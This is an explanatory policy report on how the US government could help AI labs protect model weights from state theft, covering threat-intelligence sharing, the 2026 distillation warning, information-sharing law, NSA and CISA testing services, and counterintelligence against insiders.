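The exchange of warnings starts only if an agency has been looking for threats to AI labs. The National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what all American intelligence agencies collect, ranks threats by priority. Mitch and colleagues recommend that the government check where threats to AI labs rank. If they rank low, the agencies would have few secret reports to turn into tearlines, the less classified versions that can be shared more widely.

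The other weakness is that warnings arrive slowly, because officials must agree on wording that protects the source and the lead agency must then reach the right people at each lab. A tearline may well describe events that are weeks old, so labs should keep their logs for much longer than OmniSOC's default of 30 days. A tearline is also unlikely to interrupt a theft in progress at a lab that does not cap its outgoing data, because the copying may be over within hours. It is more likely to help a lab detect the earlier stages, when the attackers are still collecting passwords and looking for the weights.

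### Tearlines compared with clearances

Alternatively, the government can clear some of a lab's staff to read the original report. Cleared staff can see how the agency knows what it claims, judge how reliable the source is and ask questions. A tearline may contain little more than an address and an instruction to block it, so the lab cannot tell whether the agency is certain or is passing on a single doubtful report.

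According to Mitch and colleagues, clearance-based sharing allows deeper collaboration but limits distribution inside the company and requires access to a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built for reading and discussing secrets. A cleared analyst cannot explain the threat to uncleared colleagues, or type a secret internet address into the lab's ordinary search software, because that would copy the secret onto an unclassified system. Tearlines therefore suit tactical warnings, which many people must act on quickly, and clearances suit strategic ones, where a few executives need to be persuaded. For a campaign in progress, an agency could brief two or three cleared managers in full and give their teams a tearline.

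Google and Microsoft already take part in classified information sharing. Newer labs may lack both the secure rooms and enough staff with security clearances to do the same. Anthropic has asked the government to speed up clearances for AI professionals.

Neither method removes the risk to the source. If six labs block the same address within an hour, the hackers may work out that an agency has found them, so agencies will sometimes stay silent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that agencies can still share what they have learned from running their own secure facilities. That helps a lab defend itself without revealing which threat prompted the advice.

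### What existing channels have achieved

The closest working model is the Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE), which the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center runs for military contractors. It handles both classified and unclassified information. The threat indicators it shares are "non-attributable", meaning that DCISE removes anything that would identify the company that reported them. It also examines contractors' compromised machines and malicious files for free, which gives companies a reason to report.

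DCISE shows that competing companies can exchange warnings through a government centre while staying anonymous to one another. Mitch and colleagues list its services but give no measure of its results, such as how many thefts it has prevented. Contractors also depend on the Defense Department for business, so they have a stronger reason to cooperate than a lab whose customers are mostly private.

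Evidence about federal sharing in general is discouraging. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, reported in 2020 that the department had done little during 2017 and 2018 to improve its sharing of threat information. Mitch and colleagues, citing that report, write that the government has set up many platforms that companies hardly used or that did not improve the quality of threat information.

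In a 2019 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of North American and British organisations that used threat intelligence, only 17 per cent named information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) or similar bodies as their primary source, and 15 to 18 per cent named a government programme. The survey is old, and a source that isn't an organisation's main one can still supply a crucial warning. But the results suggest that few security teams would rely on a government channel if they could buy something better.

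Interviewees told Mitch and colleagues that government information is sometimes irrelevant or hard to act on, and that having to deal with several agencies causes confusion. The footnote for this complaint cites one interview with an industry expert and a 2015 report by the Congressional Research Service, so the complaint may not represent the labs' general experience. The confusion over agencies is plausible, since the NSA, CISA, the FBI and the Defense Department each run a sharing programme. Mitch and colleagues want a single lead agency to deal with the labs. They also warn that a security team with more information than it can process may miss signs of an attack.

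The response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American telephone networks, is a more encouraging case. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits cooperation between companies, the FBI and other agencies with containing the intruders in the United States and getting information to 80 other countries where the group had targeted networks. Wiley Rein is a law firm that advises large companies and wants Congress to keep the law that protects sharing, but it notes that the FBI also praised the cooperation. The sharing limited the damage after the break-ins, so this case does not show that a warning can prevent one.

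### Channels for AI companies

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the US government for classified and unclassified channels between labs and intelligence agencies. The same month, OpenAI proposed a single federal contact point, the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's request does not seem to have led to a general arrangement for classified channels. Mitch and colleagues were still recommending one later that year, and in December 2026 Rosen was still calling for labs to see classified threat assessments.

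The labs have moved faster to share information among themselves. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and high-risk capabilities. CSET proposed that the Forum, which had six member companies at the time, also serve as a contact point for national security agencies. A small group of large firms can agree on terms quickly and check whether a warning is relevant to all of them. Smaller developers and customers that store a copy of the weights would receive a warning only if a member passed it on.

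In January 2025 CISA published a playbook on how companies can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protections apply and what the agency does with the reports. Reports go through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership in which CISA analyses them, removes identifying details and shares the results with other companies. Mitch and colleagues suggest expanding the playbook to explicitly cover indicators of compromise, which a lab would need in order to search for an intruder.

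The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) and assigned it to DHS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that officials were still circulating a draft memo and that he knew of no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*) and hoped to design the center well enough that the industry would not later build a parallel group (Cybersecurity Dive). The center does not appear to have launched since.

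Eight telephone and cable companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Comcast, founded their own information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) in May 2026, with their security chiefs as its first board, according to T-Mobile's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026). The sector already had a centre that dates from 1984 and includes government agencies, so the companies had decades of cooperation to build on. The labs are about as few but have much less shared history. They could begin with a special interest group inside the existing ISAC for information technology, an option that Mitch and colleagues also raise.

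A second federal effort began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a coordination group of leading AI developers and providers of essential services. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that it collects reports, checks that the flaws are real, removes duplicates and passes the reports on through a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. In Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a senior official said that engineers from industry and government would then rank and fix the flaws.

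Gold Eagle cannot order a company to repair anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at launch, the administration had not explained which agency would run daily operations or how sensitive data would be protected. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some use for Gold Eagle in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

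Gold Eagle covers only part of the weight-security problem. Cathedral reached Anthropic's meeting transcripts through other firms' business software, and repairing such software faster would close some of those routes. But flaw reports don't identify who is trying to steal a lab's weights. A collection of unrepaired flaws is also valuable to attackers, and government systems are not especially safe places to keep one. In November 2026, hackers got into systems at the Treasury and the FBI, and into an open-source analysis system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. The reported breaches were in systems other than Gold Eagle's, and officials were confident that the CIA intruders had reached nothing classified.

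The membership of these efforts is still changing. Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the government said it was bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip companies and infrastructure operators. Including cloud providers is important because they hold copies of the weights. The immediate purpose, though, was to protect infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks and move it to stronger encryption. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) argues for a dedicated AI threat fusion centre, which would add another body unless it replaced some of the existing ones.

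### The distillation warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint warning about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The warning shows what the government can tell labs in public. Distillation is a normal technique, but a company can use it to copy some of a rival model's abilities by asking the model enough questions, without obtaining the weights.

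In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

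The agencies did more than any lab could do alone. Each lab sees only its own customers, and the Chinese companies spread their requests across labs, cloud providers and resellers so that no single company would notice. They also used a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which hide the country a request comes from. The agencies named the companies and described these routes, which gave labs both strategic and operational information. Some of the detail probably came from the industry, because only providers can easily see how their accounts are used. Other details, such as how the Chinese companies tested answers for signs of tampering, seem more likely to have come from intelligence work.

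Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several behavioural warning signs: accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once, groups of accounts that act together, and sudden changes in identifying details. A lab can search its own records for all of these. It can then check the identity of suspicious customers, send them to a weaker model without telling them, or vary its answers to make them less useful as training material.

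These responses can hurt honest customers. A company that uses a model to process documents overnight also runs around the clock, and it would not know why its answers had become worse. The agencies advised stronger measures, such as altering the answers, only where the lab had confirmed malicious distillation. A lab would often need information from others to confirm this. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* lists more intelligence sharing between model providers, cloud platforms and resellers among the three immediate steps the agencies recommended.

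The warning also came late, nearly two years after the earliest activity it describes, which dates from 2024. The agencies marked it for unrestricted sharing, so every lab, cloud provider and reseller could read it, but so could the six companies, which can now change their methods. That trade-off made sense for a long-running commercial campaign that the agencies wanted to deter. A secret operation to copy a weights file would call for a private warning within days, and the distillation case offers little evidence that the agencies could deliver one.

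### Liability and antitrust

When a lab finds a match for an indicator and wants to tell the government and its rivals, its lawyers will worry that customers or shareholders could use the report to sue, that a regulator could use it against the lab, or that someone could obtain it through a public records request. Logs may also contain personal information that the lab must protect. Antitrust law is another concern because it restricts agreements between competitors, and regular private meetings between an industry's few leading companies can look like the start of one.

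The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risks of sharing threat information. Its protections, summarised in Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), let companies share this information with each other without antitrust liability and monitor their own systems for security purposes. Information they give the government is exempt from public records laws, and sharing it does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. The act also limits what federal agencies may do with the information. The act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which are technical facts about attacks and ways to stop them.

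Those terms fit a malicious file or a hacker's address well, but distillation less well. The act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service, and the act does not permit competitors to organise boycotts or exchange customer lists. The act might therefore not protect labs that pooled the names of suspicious subscribers or agreed to cut off the same reseller. That would depend on the facts, since some distillers also evaded safeguards and disguised their location. Mitch and colleagues recommend that Congress clarify that the protections cover AI labs and weaknesses specific to AI.

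The act's future is also uncertain because it depends on short-term extensions. Congress wrote it to expire on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during the government shutdown that began the next day. Congress restored it in November, let it lapse again briefly at the end of January 2026, and then renewed it until 30 September. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes another short extension that September and reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer one while he seeks changes on free speech.

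The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would renew the act until 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. As of early November, the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

Companies and trade groups describe each lapse as dangerous, and several associations told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle itself was at risk without the act. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the October 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing. It lasted about six weeks, and companies that already exchanged warnings could rely on existing contracts and habits. Labs would be setting up new arrangements, so they have more reason to wait until they know which rules will apply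 next year.

Executives and officials also lost a framework for discussing threats in spring 2025, when DHS dismantled the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), under which they had met since 2006. Its replacement, announced in mid-2026, is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council with an initial term of two years. One type, for industries outside the government's traditional list of sectors, seems to suit AI labs.

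ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protection that companies valued most in CIPAC. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, that protection let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure, and the DHS filing that sets up the new council omits it. The 2015 act replaces only part of that protection. A lab could send a rival the fingerprint of a malicious file under the act, but a frank discussion of which defences failed and what each lab plans to change goes well beyond technical indicators. Until DHS restores some protection, lawyers will probably advise lab executives to say little at ANCHOR-CI meetings.

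## Government scanning and attack testing of company networks

American agencies also help companies find weaknesses in their defences. A company that does not know where it is weak can make only limited use of a warning about a hacking group. The NSA filters, scans and tests the networks of defence contractors for free. CISA runs red teams, testers who attack an organisation as a foreign intelligence service would. Several proposals would extend these services to AI labs, but the NSA designed most of its services for much smaller companies, and the government may not have enough people for the hardest tests.

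### Free services for defence contractors

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center serves any Defense Department contractor or subcontractor, and any company with access to the department's non-public information. According to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, a company signs a simple form and chooses one or more services, which commercial providers help it set up, sometimes in less than 30 minutes. The Defense Department pays for the services. Companies do not have to report incidents to the Center, but their contracts may still require them to report to the department.

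The simplest service blocks known malicious web addresses. When someone opens a website, their computer uses the domain name system (DNS) to look up the numerical address of the site's server. A contractor that enrols sends these look-ups to a filter, which returns no address for any name on a list of malicious sites. An employee who clicks on a link to a listed site in a deceptive email therefore can't reach it, and malicious software can't find its operator's server by looking up a listed name. The list combines information from commercial sources with the NSA's own, some of which comes from intercepted communications, according to a fact sheet from the department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3, 2024).

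The filter avoids some of the delay of tearlines because the NSA can add a name to the list without writing an explanation that protects its source, and the company doesn't have to search its logs to be protected. In return, the NSA receives the look-up records and analyses them for signs of foreign hackers.

By May 2024 the filter was handling 70 million look-ups a day and had blocked billions in total. NSA (2024), the agency's review of its 2024 fiscal year, reports that the programme blocked 3.4 million threats to a group of more than 20 companies that supply US forces in Europe, and that 3.2 million of these matched indicators supplied by the NSA. Such counts exaggerate the benefit, because one infected machine can look up the same name thousands of times. The high share still suggests that the NSA's list contained a good deal that commercial lists lacked, unless the filter credits the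 NSA when a name appears on both.

The second service, which the NSA calls attack surface management, starts with an inventory of everything a company has exposed to the internet. Commercial scanners check these systems for known flaws and wrong settings. The company receives a report ranking the problems by severity and by whether attackers are already exploiting them. The inventory can be useful on its own. In 2023, some Danish energy companies left their firewalls unpatched because they did not know they owned them.

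The NSA's review describes giving this kind of support to more than 50 transport companies that carry military cargo. The agency found known flaws at several of them and saw hackers trying to exploit some. It alerted the companies, which installed patches within hours and confirmed that nobody had broken in. This is the agency's own account. By contrast, many SektorCERT members ignored its general warning of May 2023, so companies may act faster when a warning names their own machines.

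Automated penetration testing goes further and checks what an intruder could do inside the network. The company runs a commercial program, NodeZero, which can simulate an attack by an outsider or a malicious insider, with or without a valid password. The program reports which systems and data it reached. After fixing a problem, the company reruns the test to confirm that the fix works.

The NSA's first pilot found more than 25,000 weaknesses. Later results, which an NSA official presented at a conference in August 2025, cover 200 companies and 20,000 hours of testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025) reports that the tests found 50,000 weaknesses and that the companies fixed more than 70 per cent of them, leaving fewer than 15,000 open. At one research company, the testing program, made by Horizon3.ai, took five minutes to reach three million files, some of them about nuclear-powered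 submarines and aircraft carriers. Horizon3.ai planned to extend the service to 1,000 companies in 2025. The NSA and Horizon3.ai were both presenting their own work, and the counts mix trivial weaknesses with serious ones. Still, the program's access to the submarine files shows that some contractors had left basic gaps.

Few contractors use the Center's services. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that the services had about 1,600 participants in August 2025. The department relies on roughly 200,000 companies, so fewer than one in a hundred took part. The services are free and quick to set up, so price can't be the main obstacle.

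### What a lab would gain from the NSA's services

In September 2023 the NSA opened an AI Security Center within the Collaboration Center. It aims to counter foreign threats to AI systems that the government would want to use for national security, build partnerships with companies that make or use such systems, and promote good security practice. Its first guidance document was for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else, so it is much more useful to a customer that stores a copy of a model's weights than to the lab that trained the model. The NSA also joined CISA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and 20 allied bodies in publishing guidelines for AI developers.

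There is no public sign that the AI Security Center offers labs monitoring or testing as a standing service. In April 2026 the NSA still said its guidance was for national security systems and defence contractors. *After Mythos*, by Rosen and Covino, recommends that the Center extend its partnership model to labs, data centres and any other site that houses frontier weights, so that they could get voluntary help detecting threats. The Center says it already works with industry to understand threats to intellectual property, so it may do more for some labs in private.

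A lab that sells to the Pentagon should already qualify for the contractor services. The NSA official at the 2025 conference even mentioned AI companies as an example of the firms that the programme serves. Whether a lab with a strong security team would benefit is a separate question, and the answer differs by service:

| Service | Likely value at a lab with a strong security team |
|---|---|
| Blocking malicious addresses | Some on office networks, because the NSA's list includes names that the lab cannot buy. Little on weight servers, which should be able to contact only a few approved addresses |
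| Scanning internet-facing systems | Little, because the lab can buy the same scanners. An alert that a foreign group is probing a particular machine would be worth more |
| Automated penetration tests | Very little, because the lab can use its own models to look for weaknesses |
| Threat intelligence | The most, because only the government has it |

An NSA official quoted by ClearanceJobs similarly said that large contractors benefit mainly from threat intelligence, while small and medium-sized ones benefit from help with basic security. In the 2024 fiscal year, the NSA had more than 800 channels for exchanging such intelligence with industry, and analysts on both sides used them for about 35,000 exchanges.

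The basic services would probably do more good at the labs' suppliers and at smaller weight holders. The Mercor theft and Cathedral's test both showed how exposed suppliers can be. Suppliers can enrol only if they have a defence contract or access to the department's non-public information. Opening the services to companies that handle a lab's sensitive data would require a modest rule change, and someone would have to fund the added coverage.

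### What a government red team adds

A penetration test is an announced search for as many weaknesses as possible, within agreed limits and with the defenders' help (FedTech, 2025). A red team instead pursues a goal, such as reaching a weight file, and checks whether the defenders notice. In a covert test, a few company executives approve the attack without telling the security team.

Private firms also sell red-team tests, but a government team can add secret intelligence about how a particular foreign service works now, which may differ from what researchers have published. It may also know of software flaws that the suppliers don't, and can use them to test whether a lab's inner defences hold when the outer ones fail without warning.

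A foreign intelligence service also has the advantage of time. It can wait months for an employee to make a mistake and then stay inside the network for months more, whereas Cathedral's test of Anthropic took days. A short test cannot measure how long such an intruder would go unnoticed.

### CISA's eight months inside a federal agency

The most detailed public evidence on long tests comes from CISA (2024), a July report on an attack by CISA's red team on a large, unnamed civilian agency. The assessment, of a type called SILENTSHIELD, took about eight months in 2023. For about the first five months, the team imitated a foreign state's hackers without warning the agency's defenders. It then worked openly with them for three months to improve detection.

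The team entered one part of the network through a server missing an available patch and another part through a phishing email. It took control of the main office network, reached the agency's most sensitive systems and crossed into another organisation's network. The defenders noticed nothing during the first phase, even after the team had reached its goals and begun imitating less skilled hackers to attract attention. One afternoon a fault in the team's software produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic, and the agency's tools did not flag it.

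That is about three-quarters of the data that could leave a lab's weight servers in a day under the one-megabit-per-second cap described earlier. This agency would probably have wasted the extra time that such a cap provides.

The red team promptly reported the unpatched server to its contacts at the agency, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. Exploit code became public at about that time, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw.

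CISA found that the agency had too few controls to prevent or detect attacks, that it handled its logs badly, that bureaucracy and scattered teams held back its defenders, and that the agency relied too heavily on lists of known threats. The last problem also applies to the indicators in tearlines and to the matching that shared monitoring centres do. CISA advised the agency to learn what normal activity looks like and to allow only what it had approved.

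The test is strong evidence that a long engagement can reveal failures that a short one would miss, including failures to respond. It provides little evidence about the value of secret intelligence, because the team got in by ordinary means. Labs may also be harder targets than federal agencies, whose networks often include old and unfinished systems. Anthropic, for example, says it caught some of Cathedral's activity itself.

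Federal law lets CISA look for weaknesses in a federal agency's systems without that agency's authorisation, so it can attack them without notice. It has no such power over private companies. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a red-team test of a critical infrastructure organisation that had requested one. A covert test of a lab would need a similar request from the lab or a new law.

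### Two proposals for testing labs

Mitch and colleagues propose wider access to government penetration testing as one form of voluntary cooperation. Labs and government testers would start with open joint exercises and later move to covert tests. In their separate model of mandatory standards, independent government tests would help verify that developers of high-risk models comply.

Nevo's essay for the IFP proposes a more ambitious program, in which the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. They would break in physically, deceive staff and exploit unknown software flaws, and some tests would start with an insider's credentials. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

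Testing openly first suits labs better than CISA's order, which put the covert phase first. Unlike a federal agency, a lab can refuse a test, and it is more likely to agree to a covert attack by people it already knows. An open exercise also lets the lab fix obvious weaknesses before a scarce covert team spends months on its network. However, a lab that has just worked with the testers may be unusually alert, so the first covert test should come some time later.

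Two parts of the IFP plan conflict. If testers use a secret flaw and the lab must then repair it, the agency has to reveal the flaw, and the supplier will probably patch it for everyone. The agency would then lose a tool it may want for operations abroad. It could get much of the same information by asking the lab to give the testers a foothold, as if the secret flaw had worked, and measuring how far they get. Tests that start with an insider's credentials work this way, and they also address the threat of a dishonest employee, which Anthropic's risk report identifies as a gap.

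### Whether the government has enough testers

Quarterly exercises at six labs would mean 24 tests a year. If each took as long as CISA's eight-month test, the government would need 16 teams working all year. Even at three months each, it would need six. The people best able to imitate a foreign intelligence service are probably those who run American operations abroad, so each test would also take them away from some intelligence work.

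CISA's experience in 2025 shows how quickly this capacity can shrink. Thomson (2025) quotes Christopher Chenoweth, a senior penetration tester, who wrote that DOGE ended his team's contract on 28 February, affecting more than 100 people, and cut a second red team the following Wednesday. CISA denied that it had "laid off" its red team but confirmed terminating contracts, and a spokesperson told the trade press that the team was still fully operational. Both accounts can be true because contractors are not CISA employees. The figure of 100 comes from one affected contractor and includes support staff. The cuts were part of a wider reduction at the agency.

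Automation could reduce the need for human testers. Rosen and Covino want CISA and the NSA to run a pilot in which AI systems expand attack testing on federal networks. The 20,000 hours of automated tests at defence contractors equal about ten people working full time for a year, so even a small automated service can replace a good deal of routine labour. However, automated tests cannot check whether an intruder could talk their way past a receptionist, and the NSA's tool is meant for companies without their own expertise.

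A more realistic version would give each lab one long covert test every year or two, with shorter tests in between that start from an insider's account. Private testers with security clearances could do much of the work if agencies briefed them on current foreign methods. The NSA's contractor services already work this way, with the agency providing intelligence and commercial firms providing labour.

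### Exposed research and the fear of regulation

A red team that succeeds could see the unreleased models and research plans a lab most wants to protect, and some of its members might later work for a competitor. The NSA, which would run some of the tests, also wants access to the labs' models for its own purposes. A lab can reduce these risks by placing a dummy file beside the real weights and making it the target. It can also bar testers from copying research and have one of its executives follow their work in real time.

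The written results are sensitive too, because a government collection of test reports on six labs would show an attacker how to break into all of them. Each lab should therefore keep its own full report, while the agency keeps only a short summary. CISA publishes its lessons without naming the organisation it tested, but with so few labs, readers could often guess which one a detailed account described.

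A bad result in a voluntary test leads to advice, but under the mandatory regime it could contribute to penalties or a suspension of operations. A lab that expected this would have reason to narrow the test's scope or delay it. Labs will take part more openly if the testers have no enforcement role and regulators cannot use the findings against them. A regulator that needs proof of compliance could order its own tests.

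Voluntary repair has a poor record. The federal agency took more than two weeks to install one patch, and contractors left up to 30 per cent of their weaknesses unrepaired after free tests. A lab also has little reason to make an expensive repair when most of the harm from a theft would fall on others. The IFP's demand for rapid repair is therefore the part of its plan most worth keeping. As a condition of the free test, a lab could agree to repair critical weaknesses by a deadline, choose the method itself, and then let the testers try the same route again.

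## Counterintelligence support and staff vetting

A lab needs counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spying, to find out which of its employees a foreign intelligence service has approached. Attack testers cannot tell it this, though they can measure how far an intruder would get with an employee's account. The US government does some counterintelligence work for defence contractors and checks the backgrounds of people who will handle secrets. AI labs mostly have to do both themselves.

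### How spies reach a company through its people

An intelligence service can recruit someone who already works at the company. An officer strikes up an acquaintance, learns what the person wants or fears, and asks for small favours before asking for secrets. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, OpenAI trains its staff to notice these approaches. In one training scenario, a stranger who brings a child to the same playground as an employee makes small talk and then asks about work. OpenAI also warns staff about offers of money or romance and tells them to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google give similar warnings.

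A foreign intelligence service may coerce employees into helping it by threatening to reveal a secret or to harm relatives who live in its country. It can also place its own person in the company through an ordinary job application. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its share sale, wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they joined.

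Two convictions show that technology companies face such insiders. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of a foreign government, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about critics of the Saudi government for hundreds of thousands of dollars. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets. When it announced his indictment, the Justice Department said he had moved files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies.

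The Google engineer left traces on the network, but many insiders would not. Network logs would not capture a conversation in a playground or a research idea that a recruit has memorised. A hidden recorder can store sound on a memory card without using the company's network.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), the company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. OpenAI called the device sophisticated. Prosecutors described a small microcontroller with a microphone and a detachable camera sensor, listed on Amazon for $24. Both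 descriptions may be fair, since OpenAI was referring to features such as encryption, which a skilled engineer can add to cheap hardware.

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him only with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with spying, stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, although his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

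The evidence is indirect because the room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. Other cameras showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A camera the company installed afterward allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. Prosecutors also cite questions he asked a workplace tool about where executives met, and questions to a chatbot about recording audio, sent from an account associated with his wife. An unattended bag in another room held his wallet and a second, similar device.

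His motive is still in dispute. In October prosecutors pointed to his frequent messages with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. They suggested he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The judge refused bail. But in November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent.

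The judge then released him on a $1 million bond. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes him as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. Engineers often need such material for their work, so having it does not prove theft. One of his lawyers expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory.

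OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, but it did not claim to have ruled out a theft. Although a microphone cannot capture a weights file, it can pick up research methods, plans for new defences and the names of the people who control access, all of which would help someone plan a theft.

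OpenAI found the recorder first, then identified a suspect by using its own AI models to trace the device. The logs were valuable evidence once investigators knew what to look for. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* adds that prosecutors cited Alfozan's questions to an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with Saudi officials. A shared monitoring centre would have seen only an employee using a company tool with a valid account.

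### Former intelligence officers at the labs

In July 2026, before the arrest, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their testimony does not establish how often spies succeed at labs. At another House hearing, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that China combined hacking with human sources, academic partnerships and commercial investments (IANS, *US warns China stealing AI secrets*). If he is right, a lab that monitors only its network is guarding against only one of these methods.

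The labs have begun to hire people with intelligence and law enforcement experience. In November the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Constantin adds that OpenAI's head of corporate security, hired in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI now also uses turnstiles and tented areas to close off parts of its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works.

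Former officers can train staff, interview a worried employee and recognise a recruitment attempt, but they cannot search the government's files for a job applicant's name, and their knowledge of foreign services goes out of date after they leave. Smaller labs may not be able to attract them. Security consultants have an incentive to make the problem sound large. One told the Journal that catching one insider means "half a dozen" others are out there, but he offered no evidence for this.

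### What the state does for cleared contractors

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, oversees most companies that hold classified information. It also investigates people who need security clearances. Its counterintelligence agents advise contractors on which technologies foreign intelligence services want and how they try to get them. They can brief an engineer before a conference abroad and ask about odd encounters afterwards.

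Cleared contractors must report suspicious contacts to DCSA, including attempts by anyone to get classified information without permission or to compromise a cleared employee. They must also report possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI, which can open a criminal investigation. Usually an employee tells the company's security officer, who passes the report on.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can compare one contractor's report with reports from other contractors. A stranger who asks one company about a radar component may be a student. If the same stranger has asked five companies about five parts of the same radar, DCSA has good reason to warn the other contractors and refer the matter to the FBI.

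The yearly number of reports is a poor measure of how well counterintelligence support works. Suppose, with invented figures, that foreign services make 10,000 approaches a year and better training raises the share that employees report from 20% to 40%. Reports to DCSA would rise from 2,000 to 4,000, although the amount of spying had not changed. The total also includes harmless enquiries and leaves out approaches to employees who were successfully recruited, since they do not report themselves. The number of approaches that DCSA or the FBI stopped would be a better measure, but many of those cases end quietly with a warning to the employee.

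These duties protect classified information and the people cleared to handle it. Model weights are normally unclassified commercial property, so a lab would generally have no duty to report a stranger who questioned an uncleared engineer about them. OpenAI called the FBI about the recorder in 2026 but did not call it after the forum intrusion in 2023.

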